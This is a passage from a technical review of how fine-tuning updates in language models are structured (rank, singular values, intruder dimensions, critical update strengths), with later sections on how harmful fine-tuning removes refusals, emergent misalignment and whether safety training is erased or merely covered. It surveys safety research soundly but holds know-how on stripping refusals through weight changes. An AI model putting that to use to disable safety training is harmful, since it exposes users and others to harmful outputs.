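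effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

This measure equals n when n directions share the energy equally. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to track LoRA updates in eight Llama and Qwen models. For the middle update in the table, it is about 720 because the update has so many weak directions. A researcher could describe the same matrix as having rank 1,000, 720, 11 or 1, depending on the measure.

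### Reinforcement learning changes few weights but many directions

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released models before and after reinforcement learning (in which they include DPO). Between 68.5 and 96 percent of the weights changed by no more than 0.00001. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, only 6 to 15 percent changed that little.

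The updates were nonetheless almost full-rank. In the four models for which the researchers report rank, the average was 99.2 to 99.8 percent of the maximum. One of the four was an 8-billion-weight chat model trained with DPO. A sparse matrix can have high rank. For example, the identity matrix in the table above has full rank although 99.9 percent of its entries are zero.

Much of the sparsity comes from rounding. Models usually store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, and *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) calculates that this format loses any change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight. A weight of 0.02 would have to move by about 0.00008 before the stored value changed. With a learning rate of one millionth, typical of reinforcement learning, that would take about 80 steps in the same direction.

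*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with a test that accounts for the format. Reinforcement learning left between 36 and 92 percent of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 percent for supervised fine-tuning. Raising the learning rate removed most of the sparsity.

Rounding can also raise the algebraic rank. Suppose training produces the rank-one update on the left, measured in the smallest steps that the format can store:

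```
| 0.9  0.6 |        | 1  1 |
| 0.6  0.4 |   →    | 1  0 |
```

Rounding each entry to the nearest whole step gives the matrix on the right, which has rank two. The stored weights can therefore have nearly full rank even if the change during training was much simpler. It would also be a mistake to infer a simple change from a matrix with only a few nonzero entries, because such a matrix doesn't necessarily contain a simple pattern.

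Rounding doesn't explain which weights change. Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and methods. In a typical matrix from one middle layer, the sets of changed weights had an overlap of about 0.58, compared with about 0.43 expected for unrelated sets. The overlap disappeared when they rotated the base weights in a way that left the model's behavior the same, so the pattern depends on how the base weights are arranged.

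Runs that change similar weights can still change them in different ways. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that separate supervised runs converge on shared principal directions, but separate reinforcement learning runs do not. It also reports that sparsity falls as training continues.

### How much of the update lies in the strongest directions

Full fine-tuning updates are not low-rank by most measures of energy. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) counted the singular values of a supervised update that were larger than 1 percent of the largest one, and the count was 97 percent of full rank. The same count for the difference between two random initializations of the model, which is pure noise, was 99.6 percent. Because this measure gives nearly the same result for a trained update as for noise, it can't show how complex the learning was.

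An update can be spread over hundreds of directions and still barely change the stable rank of the model's weights if it is small relative to the base weights. *GRRR* (2026) measured 42 stages of post-training in models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. One supervised update had a stable rank of 382, so its strongest direction held only about 0.3 percent of its energy. Adding it to the base weights raised their stable rank by only about 5, or 1.3 percent of the update's stable rank.

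Reinforcement learning updates are only slightly more concentrated. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) found the same pattern in many of them. The first singular value was large, the next few fell quickly and the rest declined slowly, so most of the energy lay outside the first direction. If functional rank followed energy, keeping only the first direction would destroy most of what the model had learned.

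### Cutting full updates to one direction

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, ran this test on models with up to 32 billion weights. They took updates from training that was free to change every weight, kept only the strongest direction of each update matrix, and added it to the base model. When the updates came from reinforcement learning, the resulting models kept an average of 99.17 percent of the fully trained models' accuracy.

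Other kinds of training gave very different results. The table shows accuracy on 500 mathematics problems as a share of the fully trained model's accuracy. In on-policy distillation, a model generates answers and learns from a stronger model's assessment of them.

| Training method | Top direction's share of the norm | One direction kept | Top 1% kept | Top 50% kept | Top 90% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
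| Reinforcement learning | 19.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DPO | 11.4% | 62.25% | 71.5% | 88.25% | 93.25% |
| On-policy distillation | 10.5% | 56.4% | 64.5% | 80.25% | 89.25% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.7% | 2.5% | 3% | 12.25% | 46.75% |

Shares of accuracy can overstate what one direction contributes, because a model that could already solve many of the problems would keep much of its accuracy without any update. A cleaner test comes from Cai and colleagues, who trained a model with 4 billion weights to play simplified poker. It won 3 percent of its games after the first twentieth of training and 65 percent at the end. With only the strongest direction of each matrix's update, it won 62 percent, so that direction must have produced nearly all of the improvement.

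However, the test was generous in another way. Besides deleting the other directions, the researchers strengthened the remaining one until its norm matched that of the full update. The top direction had only 19.3 percent of the full update's norm (3.7 percent of its energy), so it had to become about five times as strong. Accuracy peaked at roughly 0.7 of the full norm, which is still between three and four times the direction's natural strength.

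The reinforcement learning result shows that one direction can produce the behavior, but not that the other directions contributed nothing. Cai and colleagues found that several other strong directions also improved reasoning when tested one at a time. Strengthening the first direction may have made up for the loss of others that had the same effect. Schuessler and colleagues made no such adjustment in their recurrent networks.

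For supervised fine-tuning, the adjustment made the top direction about 13 times as strong, and the resulting model scored only 2.5 percent. The base model was probably much more accurate, since it reached 62 percent after only a twentieth of its reinforcement learning. The oversized direction may therefore have damaged the model, in which case the low score is weak evidence about functional rank.

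This doesn't explain the last column. The weakest tenth of the directions hold at most a tenth of the energy, so restoring the norm after deleting them requires scaling up the remaining directions by at most about 5 percent. Yet the supervised model lost more than half of its accuracy when they were deleted. This is the clearest evidence so far that a full update can have a high functional rank.

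It is unclear how far that result generalizes. The supervised run used a learning rate ten times that of the reinforcement learning runs and trained on about 100,000 worked solutions. Schuessler and colleagues found that high learning rates led to higher-rank changes in their sentence classifier, so the difference might come partly from these training settings. A fair comparison would use the same problems and match the size of the updates.

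The reinforcement learning result also fits the view that fine-tuning steers existing features. When the rank-one model generated the first 20 tokens of an answer and the base model generated the rest, accuracy was close to that of the fully trained model. The base model could evidently do most of the reasoning already, and the single direction helped it start well.

Functional rank also depends on which behavior researchers test. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* attributes reasoning gains mainly to the first direction, but it attributes safety and robustness to the many weaker ones. If that is right, a truncated model could keep its mathematical ability but lose some of its refusals.

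### Reasoning gains from 13 numbers

Thinking Machines' finding that rank-one LoRA can match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning still involved about 3 million trained numbers. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced this to a handful. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix as follows:

W = W₀ + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V hold the top few singular directions of W₀ and their singular values. Each Pᵢ is a small, fixed random matrix that mixes those directions. Training adjusts only the numbers vᵢ. Every weight matrix in the model can share these numbers, so changing one of them can alter the whole model even though the update to each matrix has low rank.

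The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics with reinforcement learning. Its average score on six tests was as follows:

| Trained numbers | Average score | Share of the full improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3 | 0% |
| 13 | 50.1 | 66% |
| 196 | 53.2 | 87% |
| 7.6 billion (full fine-tuning) | 55.2 | 100% |

Thirteen parameters occupy 26 bytes, so most of the mathematical ability must come from the base model. The smaller 3B version gained only 29 percent of the full improvement when 16 parameters were trained. Qwen models needed fewer parameters than Llama models. Morris and colleagues suggest this may be because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems. As with intrinsic dimension, the number of parameters needed appears to measure how much the base model learned in pretraining.

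With only 13 trained parameters, the model scored 91 percent on a set of school mathematics problems after reinforcement learning and 83 percent after supervised training. The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper gives the model's score before this training as 76 percent in one place and 88.2 percent in another, but this doesn't affect the gap between the two methods.

Like Thinking Machines, the researchers point to how little information a reward carries. They add that supervised training has to fit the many details of a worked solution, such as its wording, that don't affect whether the answer is right. Rewarding a model for refusing might likewise take fewer parameters than training it to imitate particular refusals.

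*How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) showed that such small updates can be found without gradients. A program tried values for the trained numbers, counted how many problems the model solved and used that count to choose the next values. In ten models from four families, this search matched or beat reinforcement learning when it had at most four numbers to set, although most of its advantage came from Qwen models. For models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the search needed about 2,000 answers on average to pass the final accuracy that reinforcement learning reached after 101,000.

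A small parameter count still doesn't show what unrestricted training would do. TinyLoRA changes the base weights along their strongest directions, but Zhu and colleagues found that full reinforcement learning mostly avoids those directions. When they trained only the weights most closely associated with those directions, performance became much worse. Very different updates can evidently lead to similar gains.

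Where an update acts can matter more than how large it is. Thinking Machines found that LoRA on attention matrices alone did worse than LoRA on other parts of the model, even when they raised its rank so that both trained the same number of parameters.

### LoRA often uses less rank than it has

Another way to study this is to give LoRA more rank than it needs. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Steele, 2026) found that the gradients of LoRA matrices had an effective rank near 1 regardless of the adapter's rank. If training always changes the weights in about one direction, extra rank should have little effect on how much a model forgets when it learns a new task.

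In artificial tasks, the standard deviation of forgetting across ranks from 1 to 32 was only 0.8 percent of the mean. On real benchmarks, it was about 10 percent in a language model and 19 percent in an image model. Expressing the variation this way makes the differences look small. In the image model, accuracy on earlier tasks dropped by 8.6 points at rank 4 and 13.5 points at rank 8, a drop more than 50 percent larger. Steele tested only three ranks on the real benchmarks and cautions that the results don't rule out moderate effects of rank.

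The gradient result also does not determine the rank of the finished update. A sum of two rank-one steps, one along (1, 0) and one along (0, 1), has rank two. The update stays close to rank one only if the direction remains nearly the same throughout training. LoRA constrains training from the start, so it may reach a different solution than full fine-tuning. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA creates intruder dimensions, which are strong new directions that full fine-tuning does not produce.

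### When a low-rank solution must exist

Mathematical results explain why low-rank solutions often exist. *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape* (Nguyen-Chi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that updates fit the training data equally well if they act identically on every training input. Suppose all the inputs to a layer point along (1, 1). The matrices M and P from the first section both turn (1, 1) into (10, −10), so they fit the data equally well, although M has rank two and P has rank one.

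A penalty can break the tie. The trace norm of a matrix is the sum of its singular values, which is 12 for M and 10 for P, so a penalty on the trace norm favors P. In general, let H be the matrix whose columns are the inputs to a layer with m outputs. If all the other weights are frozen, the loss depends on an update T only through the product TH. Nguyen-Chi and colleagues prove that the penalized problem has a best solution whose rank r satisfies

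r(r + 1)/2 ≤ m × rank(H)

They prove tighter limits for attention layers. With ten training sequences of ten tokens each, the update to one attention head's query matrix needs a rank of at most 90. But such a matrix typically has only 128 rows, so its rank can't exceed 128 in any case. With 200 sequences, the theorem gives no tighter limit than that. It therefore guarantees low rank for very small datasets or very repetitive inputs, but not for ordinary fine-tuning.

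The theorem also assumes a trace-norm penalty on the update, which full fine-tuning usually lacks. LoRA has an equivalent penalty when developers apply weight decay, which shrinks A and B during training. Even when a low-rank solution exists, training may not find it.

*Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (Xu, Yaras and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the training process itself, without a penalty. It studies networks with d inputs and K outputs, where K is much smaller than d. The error on each example has only K entries, one per output, so the gradient of the first layer in a linear network can have rank at most K. A smooth activation function is nearly linear for small inputs, so if the starting weights are small, the gradient stays mostly within K directions.

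For a two-layer network, the researchers prove that most of the change in the first layer stays in a fixed block of rank at most 2K, which depends only on the starting weights and the first gradient. The change in the remaining directions at each step depends on how far the leading gradient directions have turned and how strong the gradient is beyond its first K directions. In one experiment with 32 inputs and four outputs, this would leave 8 main directions and 24 that hardly change.

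The proof assumes a fixed output layer and uncorrelated inputs with equal variance. In experiments, deeper networks with smooth activations behaved similarly under several optimizers, including Adam. Networks with ReLU, an activation function with a corner at zero, changed more outside the main directions.

Many language models use smooth activations, but they have far too many outputs for the theorem, which requires K to be less than half of d. A model with vectors 4,096 numbers long would need fewer than 2,048 outputs, whereas recent Llama and Qwen models choose among more than 100,000 tokens. Training a model to choose between refusing and complying might behave more like a problem with few outputs, especially if the reward depends only on that choice. No theorem yet covers this case, and Balzano and colleagues note that most existing theory concerns linear networks.

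### Do language models match the recurrent networks?

Schuessler and colleagues measured functional rank, so reports of nearly full algebraic rank in language models don't contradict their result. Language models match the recurrent networks on functional rank after some kinds of training but not others. The closest match is reinforcement learning on mathematics, where one direction per matrix was enough once researchers strengthened it. For safety training with DPO, Perin and colleagues needed only three to six directions to stop harmful answers. Supervised training on worked solutions is the main counterexample.

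The solvable recurrent model and a language model trained with reinforcement learning differ in how much of the update's energy lies in the strongest direction, even where their functional ranks agree. In the recurrent model, the second singular value was only 3 to 6 percent of the first, so the strongest direction held more than 99 percent of the energy. In the language model, it held about 4 percent. The first direction in the recurrent model removes the error before the others can grow, but this doesn't explain why about 96 percent of the energy in the language model lies in other directions. Rounding and noisy gradients could produce part of it, and some of the other directions may duplicate the first.

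To test whether the rest of a fine-tuning update also carries the learned behavior, researchers could delete the update's strongest direction and keep everything else. If the behavior disappeared, the remainder would be mostly noise. If it survived, the model would have learned the behavior in several directions, and anyone removing it by subtracting directions from the weights would have to find them all.

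Whether refusal updates are low-rank may depend on how developers trained the model to refuse, because the supervised part of safety training could have a much higher functional rank than the rest. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found a high stable rank in the supervised refusal updates they measured, but they didn't test how many of the updates' directions refusal depended on.

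## Is there a critical update strength in real language models?

The recurrent theory's most distinctive prediction is that an update has no lasting effect until its strength passes a critical value. In a recurrent network, that value depends on eigenvalues. A language model doesn't usually feed a matrix's output back into the same matrix, so researchers have looked for a threshold in the singular values instead. They have found one for LoRA, and crossing it is associated with forgetting what the model learned in pretraining. But models can learn new behavior without crossing it, and experiments have not yet linked it to the loss of refusals.

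### A threshold for singular values

Take a large square matrix W₀ of independent random numbers, scaled so that its singular values run from 0 to 2. Add a rank-one update θuvᵀ, where u and v are random directions of length one and θ is the strength of the update. The update pushes a singular value above 2 only if θ is greater than 1. The outlier then sits at θ + 1/θ, and its singular vector has a squared overlap of 1 − 1/θ² with the direction that the update planted:

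| Strength θ | Largest singular value | Squared overlap with the planted direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| 2.0 | 2.50 | 0.75 |
| 3.0 | 3.33 | 0.89 |

To see where the threshold comes from, let φ(z) be the average of z/(z² − σ²) over all singular values σ of W₀. A number z above 2 is a singular value of the new matrix if

φ(z) = 1/θ

For this random matrix, φ(z) = (z − √(z² − 4))/2, which equals 1 at z = 2 and falls toward zero as z grows. If θ is less than 1, 1/θ is greater than 1, so the equation has no solution. If θ is greater than 1, the solution is z = θ + 1/θ.

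Unlike an eigenvalue outlier, a singular-value outlier does not require the read and write directions to overlap. Here those directions, u and v, are random and almost at right angles, so the update barely affects the eigenvalues even when it produces a large singular value.

The layer's output also doesn't jump at the threshold. For the input v, the output is W₀v + θu, so an update with θ = 0.75 contributes half as much as one with θ = 1.5, although only the stronger one creates an outlier. Crossing the singular-value threshold means that the updated matrix begins to amplify one direction more than the base matrix amplifies any.

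### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues discovered intruder dimensions in 2024 by comparing the ten strongest singular vectors of each fine-tuned matrix with all the singular vectors of the pretrained one. A fine-tuned vector counted as an intruder if its cosine similarity with every pretrained vector was below a chosen cutoff. In LLaMA2-7B, LoRA produced intruders at ranks up to at least 256, but a model trained on math had none at rank 2,048. Full fine-tuning almost never produced any.

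To test whether intruders cause forgetting, the researchers weakened the strongest one in each matrix after training. They measured forgetting as the increase in the model's error on text like its pretraining data. In a LLaMA2-7B model trained on math at rank 256, cutting these intruders to 30 percent of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered math accuracy by only 0.1 percent. Weakening pretrained directions of similar strength increased forgetting.

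At rank 16, however, the same cut lowered math accuracy by 15 percent. When an adapter has few directions, its intruders evidently hold part of what the model has learned and also cause forgetting.

The cosine test can also count a direction as new when it isn't. An equal mixture of five pretrained singular vectors has a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with each of them. A cutoff of 0.5 would label it an intruder, although it lies in their span.

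Wang, Gu and Huang (2026), in *VeFA*, also object to the test, because reordering a network's hidden units changes the cosines but not its outputs. They instead measure how much of a vector lies within the span of the leading pretrained directions. To avoid creating intruders, they propose a fine-tuning method that only rescales the inputs to each layer. It performed about as well as LoRA on their tasks and caused less forgetting, which suggests that learning a task does not require intruders.

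### Calculating the threshold from pretrained weights

Shuttleworth and colleagues expected an intruder to appear when a random update is stronger than the largest singular value of the pretrained matrix. In the random example above, this condition would require θ > 2, twice the true threshold. *The Intruder Threshold* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) replaces this condition with a calculation that uses all the singular values of the pretrained matrix, based on a theorem that Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi published in 2012.

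For a square matrix, the critical strength is θ̄ = 1/φ(z₀), where z₀ is a point just above the largest singular value. A rectangular matrix needs a correction for its shape. If c is the ratio of its shorter side to its longer side, then

θ̄ = 1/√D(z₀), with D(z) = φ(z) × [cφ(z) + (1 − c)/z]

A LoRA update has the strength γσ₁(BA), where σ₁(BA) is the largest singular value of BA and γ = α/r is the usual scaling factor. The update therefore reaches the threshold when someone multiplies it by

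s* = θ̄ / (γσ₁(BA))

Suppose θ̄ is 3 and γ is 2. If σ₁(BA) is 0.5, the update's strength is 1, and it would have to be three times as strong to create an outlier. If σ₁(BA) is 2, s* is 0.75, so the trained adapter has already crossed the threshold. Developers can calculate θ̄ before training, but s* depends on the strength of the trained update.

The choice of z₀ matters because φ(z) becomes infinite at the largest singular value, so the threshold would be zero if z₀ were exactly there. Xie and Alanwar varied z₀ from 0.01 to 3 percent above that value, and in five of their seven models the threshold changed by a median factor of 2.2 to 2.4. They consider this stable enough, but the change is large for a prediction they judge by whether it comes within a factor of two.

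### How accurate the prediction is

The researchers trained 18 adapters on seven models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Mamba, which has no attention. For each of the 9,840 adapted matrices, they multiplied the update by 25 factors spanning a hundredfold range and recorded the smallest factor that produced an intruder.

On average across adapters, the predicted threshold was within a factor of two of the measured one for 82 percent of matrices. The rank correlation between predicted and measured thresholds averaged 0.66 and ranged from 0.33 to 0.86. Given one matrix with an intruder at the trained strength and one without, the formula ranked the first as closer to crossing the threshold about 89 percent of the time (an AUC of 0.89).

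Simpler predictions did almost as well on some of these measures:

| Prediction | Within a factor of two | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Main formula | 82% | 0.66 |
| Largest singular value used in place of θ̄ | 71% | 0.72 |
| One constant for each adapter | 83% | None |
| Combined formula | 98% | 0.83 |

The constant is each adapter's median measured threshold. It does well because matrices in the same adapter tend to have similar thresholds. Xie and Alanwar reply that nobody could know this constant without first running the scans it is supposed to predict. It also gives every matrix the same value, so it can't show which will cross first. They describe accuracy within a factor of two as the weakest part of their result and put more weight on the ranking.

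The reply answers the objection about the constant, but using only the largest singular value of each pretrained matrix gave a slightly higher rank correlation than the main formula.

The combined formula is stronger evidence that the full calculation is worthwhile. It takes the geometric mean of two estimates of the threshold. The first comes from the main formula, which overestimates the threshold when a matrix has a few isolated, very large singular values. The second ignores those values and tends to underestimate the threshold. The researchers chose this combination after seeing results from their own adapters, so the 98 percent could partly reflect that choice. But the combined formula was also correct within a factor of two for 99.7 percent of matrices in six adapters that other people had trained, which the researchers had not used to choose it.

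### Why trained adapters cross early

The formula assumes that an update points in a random direction relative to the pretrained matrix. To check how much this matters, Xie and Alanwar built five artificial updates for about 24 matrices in Qwen2.5-7B. All had the same norm, set at twice the predicted threshold:

| Artificial update | Result as its strength increased |
|---|---|
| One random direction | Intruders in every matrix, at the predicted strength |
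| 16 random directions | Intruders at about three times that strength |
| One direction aligned with the strongest pretrained directions | No intruders at any strength |
| Several directions aligned with the strongest pretrained directions | No intruders at any strength |
| One direction aligned with weaker pretrained directions | An outlier at about the predicted strength, but no intruder |

Dividing the norm equally among 16 directions leaves each with a quarter of the strength, so by a simple calculation the threshold should be four times higher. The measured threshold was three times higher. The last case also shows that an outlier isn't always an intruder, since an update can strengthen a direction that the matrix already had.

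The formula typically overestimated the strength at which trained adapters produced intruders by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5. Across the researchers' own adapters and the external ones, the median ratio of measured to predicted threshold was 0.80. The researchers found two main reasons for the gap.

A trained update overlaps more with some pretrained directions than with others, and the distribution of its overlaps makes an intruder easier to create. Replacing the assumption of equal overlaps with the measured ones raised the ratio to 0.90. An adapter also has several directions, and the strongest is not always the first to cross. Checking every direction raised the ratio to 0.95, about as close to 1 as the spacing of the measurements allowed.

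They also tested whether the base matrix was already sending the update's read direction toward its write direction, which would help the update cross the threshold sooner. The term for this effect was positive in 50.0 percent of cases, as expected by chance, and including it made the predictions worse. If fine-tuning mostly amplified each matrix's existing connections, the term should usually be positive. This is some evidence against the simplest form of the feature view, although features can also depend on several layers working together.

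### Where forgetting begins

To measure forgetting, Xie and Alanwar strengthened each adapter and calculated the model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options that the model is choosing among at each step, so a higher value means worse predictions:

| Adapter | Median measured threshold | Trained strength | Twice as strong | Four times as strong |
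|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, math, rank 256 | 0.65 | 9.7 | 9,092 | Not reported |
| Mamba-2.8B, math, rank 256 | 1.00 | 9.8 | 14.2 | 2,478 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, math, rank 256 | 1.74 | 7.2 | 13.7 | 15,562 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions, rank 16 | 3.80 | 6.7 | 6.8 | 7.8 |

Forgetting was defined as starting when perplexity exceeded 1.5 times the base model's value. Across 16 adapters, the update strength at which this happened had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the median threshold and was typically 1.4 times the threshold.

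The correlation uses measured thresholds, so it links forgetting to the appearance of intruders but does not test the formula directly. It is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers looked for the onset of forgetting only between 0.5 and 3 times each adapter's threshold. But all 16 adapters began to forget within that range, which would be unlikely if forgetting were unrelated to the threshold. The relationship was looser in a second, larger batch of adapters, where forgetting began between 0.28 and 2.97 times the threshold.

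A stronger update might also cause both intruders and forgetting without one causing the other. To separate these possibilities, the researchers strengthened only the matrices predicted to be past their thresholds, then only the others, adding the same total norm each time. In Mistral, perplexity reached 9,340 in the first case and 39 in the second, but 221 of the 224 adapted matrices were past their thresholds, so the comparison group had only three. In Qwen, where the groups had 143 and 53 matrices, perplexity rose by 4.20 and 2.69, a ratio of about 1.6. Being past the threshold seems to matter, but the 240-fold difference in Mistral probably exaggerates the effect.

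Knowing each matrix's threshold also gave little practical advantage over making the whole update weaker. Keeping every matrix in the Mistral adapter below 70 percent of its threshold reduced the increase in perplexity from 4.71 to 1.77. Scaling down all the matrices by the same factor worked about equally well. Halving the learning rate worked better, with an increase of 1.12.

### Learning without outliers

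Results from full fine-tuning are the main problem for any theory in which new behavior requires an outlier. Xie and Alanwar fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data they used for LoRA. The update to each matrix was spread over roughly 385 directions in Qwen and 345 in Llama. Outside the leading pretrained directions, the strongest part of an update typically reached 0.5 percent of the threshold in Qwen and 0.8 percent in Llama. All 420 matrices stayed below their thresholds, yet the models performed about as well on the new task as those trained with LoRA.

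The researchers attribute the difference to full fine-tuning spreading its changes across many directions. Spreading a fixed norm evenly over 385 directions makes each about 20 times weaker than a single direction with the same norm. This doesn't fully explain why the full fine-tuning updates were 100 to 200 times below the threshold, so they were probably also smaller or better aligned with strong pretrained directions.

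Outliers are not necessary for learning with LoRA either. Halving the Mistral adapter's learning rate reduced the share of matrices past the threshold from 91 to 27 percent, and the adapter scored 68.8 percent on school math problems, compared with 64.6 percent at the original rate. In OLMo-2, none of the matrices in the rank-256 adapter had intruders at the trained strength.

The same probably holds for refusals. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, found that harmful training eliminated almost all of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals, both with full fine-tuning and with LoRA. They did not compare those updates with the intruder threshold. But if their full fine-tuning updates were as far below it as the ones described earlier, the model lost its refusals without any outliers.

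These results don't rule out a critical strength of another kind. Many weak changes in different matrices could together push the model's internal activity past some limit, even if no single matrix has an outlier. Measuring forgetting is also a poor substitute for testing safety, because a model that has stopped refusing harmful requests can still answer them fluently, while one with a perplexity of 9,000 can hardly write a sentence.

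### Refusals under random changes to the weights

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, measured refusals directly as they changed the weights of four open chat models in random directions. Refusals stayed almost intact within a certain distance of the original weights, a region the researchers called a "safety basin". Beyond it, refusals collapsed, while scores on math, history and policy tests declined gradually.

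*AsFT* (2025) formalizes this idea by defining a model's safety basin as the range of changes along random directions for which the attack success rate stays below a chosen limit. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) concludes from the same idea that fine-tuning usually reduces capabilities gradually but can destroy safety suddenly.

The basin is evidence that refusals have a threshold, but it doesn't support the low-rank explanation. A random change to every weight has nearly full rank and no dominant direction, so it should not create an outlier. A more likely cause is the steep function that determines which words a model produces, which could hide a gradual weakening of refusals until they were close to failing.

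The collapse may also be less abrupt than it looks. Peng and colleagues used 20 steps along each direction. If these steps cover the range in their safety score, which extends to half the norm of the weights either way, neighboring points are about 5 percent of that norm apart, and safety could decline gradually between them. They also counted any answer without a typical refusal phrase as a successful attack, even an incoherent one, although they report that the altered models still wrote fluently.

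A wide basin in random directions doesn't guarantee protection against fine-tuning, because fine-tuning moves the weights in a direction that is far from random. The linear recurrent model's trained behavior, for example, survived a large random change but not a much smaller one in the right direction. Peng and colleagues nevertheless propose predicting how well a model will resist harmful fine-tuning from its average safety across nearby weights. On this measure, which runs from 0 to 100, LLaMA2-7B-chat scored 85 and Vicuna-7B scored 73. After the same harmful training, attacks succeeded 85 percent of the time on LLaMA2 and 89 percent on Vicuna. This agrees with the prediction, but the difference is small and involves only two models.

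### Refusals as an update grows

The most direct test of the recurrent prediction is to scale a single trained update. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) scaled weight updates that shift the preferences of Llama-3.1-8B. Harmlessness and helpfulness scores changed smoothly as the scaling factor rose from 0 to 1, with no sign of a critical value.

However, these scores are averages over many prompts. Suppose the model switches abruptly from complying to refusing on each prompt, but the switching points are spread evenly between 20 and 80 percent of the full update. The average refusal rate would then rise in a straight line over that range. A smooth average therefore rules out a single critical strength shared by all prompts, but each prompt could still have its own.

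Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, compared adapters of different sizes instead of scaling one. Paul trained adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 50 to 2,000 steps to make the model prefer harmful answers. On average, the resulting models complied with 26.6 percent of harmful requests, compared with 11.2 percent for models trained on good answers. Compliance rose with training length and leveled off between 1,000 and 2,000 steps. Ranking the adapters by update norm gave almost exactly the same order as ranking them by harmful compliance, with a correlation of about 0.99.

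That correlation does not show whether compliance rose gradually or jumped. Rank correlation depends only on order, so it would be 1 both for compliance rates of 11, 12, 13 and 14 percent and for rates of 11, 12, 50 and 51 percent. The result is also exploratory and comes from only eight adapters on one small model.

The norm was informative only among updates trained for the same purpose. Paul also trained adapters to prefer unhelpful answers. They had the same norms as the harmful adapters after the same number of steps, but models using them complied with only 15.3 percent of harmful requests. There can't be a single critical norm for losing safety if the effect depends so strongly on the update's direction.

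The study also tested adapters built directly from steering directions, without training. These made the model repeat meaningless text at every strength tested. One automated grader rated 99.4 percent of these answers unsafe, but GPT-4o found none of 300 harmful. Researchers who strengthen an update until the model breaks down could therefore mistake a sudden loss of coherence for a threshold at which the model becomes unsafe.

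### Sudden changes during training

Training also makes an update stronger, so an abrupt change in behavior during training could mean that the update has crossed a threshold. In emergent misalignment, the best-known example, the sharp turns in adapter direction that Rao and colleagues looked for did not reliably match changes in behavior. In later rounds of training, the direction fluctuated repeatedly whether the model was becoming more or less aligned, and the size of the gradients showed no clear turning point either.

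The usual cutoff for misaligned answers, an alignment score of 30 out of 100, can also make a gradual change look sudden. If every answer's score fell steadily from 60 to 10 over 100 steps, the misalignment rate would stay at zero for 60 steps and then jump to 100 percent.

Measurements inside the model suggest that refusals weaken gradually. *RefusalGuard* (2026) tracked the directions associated with refusing in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct during harmful fine-tuning. Harmful requests activated these directions less and less, both with LoRA and with a method that edits activations. *SafeEvo* (2026) studied the opposite process, adding safety training to a base version of Llama-3-8B. The set of components responsible for refusals changed gradually over the first several checkpoints.

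Accelerating harm can also look sudden without any threshold. Springer and colleagues argue that their fourth-power law explains the seemingly abrupt safety failures seen in practice. If harm followed that law exactly, half of it would occur in the last 16 percent of training.

A direct test would scale a finished safety update and a finished harmful update in small steps. At each step, it would record the model's answer to each prompt and how strongly the model favors refusing over complying. If that preference changed smoothly while the answers switched abruptly, the switch would come from how the model chooses words. If the preference itself jumped at a similar strength on many prompts while the answers remained coherent, that would support the recurrent prediction. Repeating the test with LoRA and full fine-tuning would show whether such a jump requires an outlier.

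## Does later training erase safety training or cover it?

When harmful fine-tuning stops a model from refusing, it may have erased the safety training or only covered it, leaving it in the weights with something else overriding it. In the recurrent theory, a second low-rank term can switch off a behavior while the term that produced it stays in place. Restoring a covered behavior should take less training than first learning it. Likewise, a developer who repairs a misaligned model may only have covered the misalignment.

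### Hidden quantities that shape learning

In the linear rank-one network that Yoav Ger and Omri Barak analyze in *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs*, input enters along u, the recurrent term reads along n and writes along m, and w reads out the activity. Four overlaps, each divided by the number of units, determine the output:

| Overlap | What it controls |
|---|---|
| w·u | How much input passes straight to the output |
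| n·u | How much input the recurrent term picks up |
| n·m | How strongly the term feeds back on itself |
| w·m | How much of the term's activity reaches the output |

The six hidden quantities, which affect learning but not the output, are u·m, w·n and the squared lengths of the four vectors.

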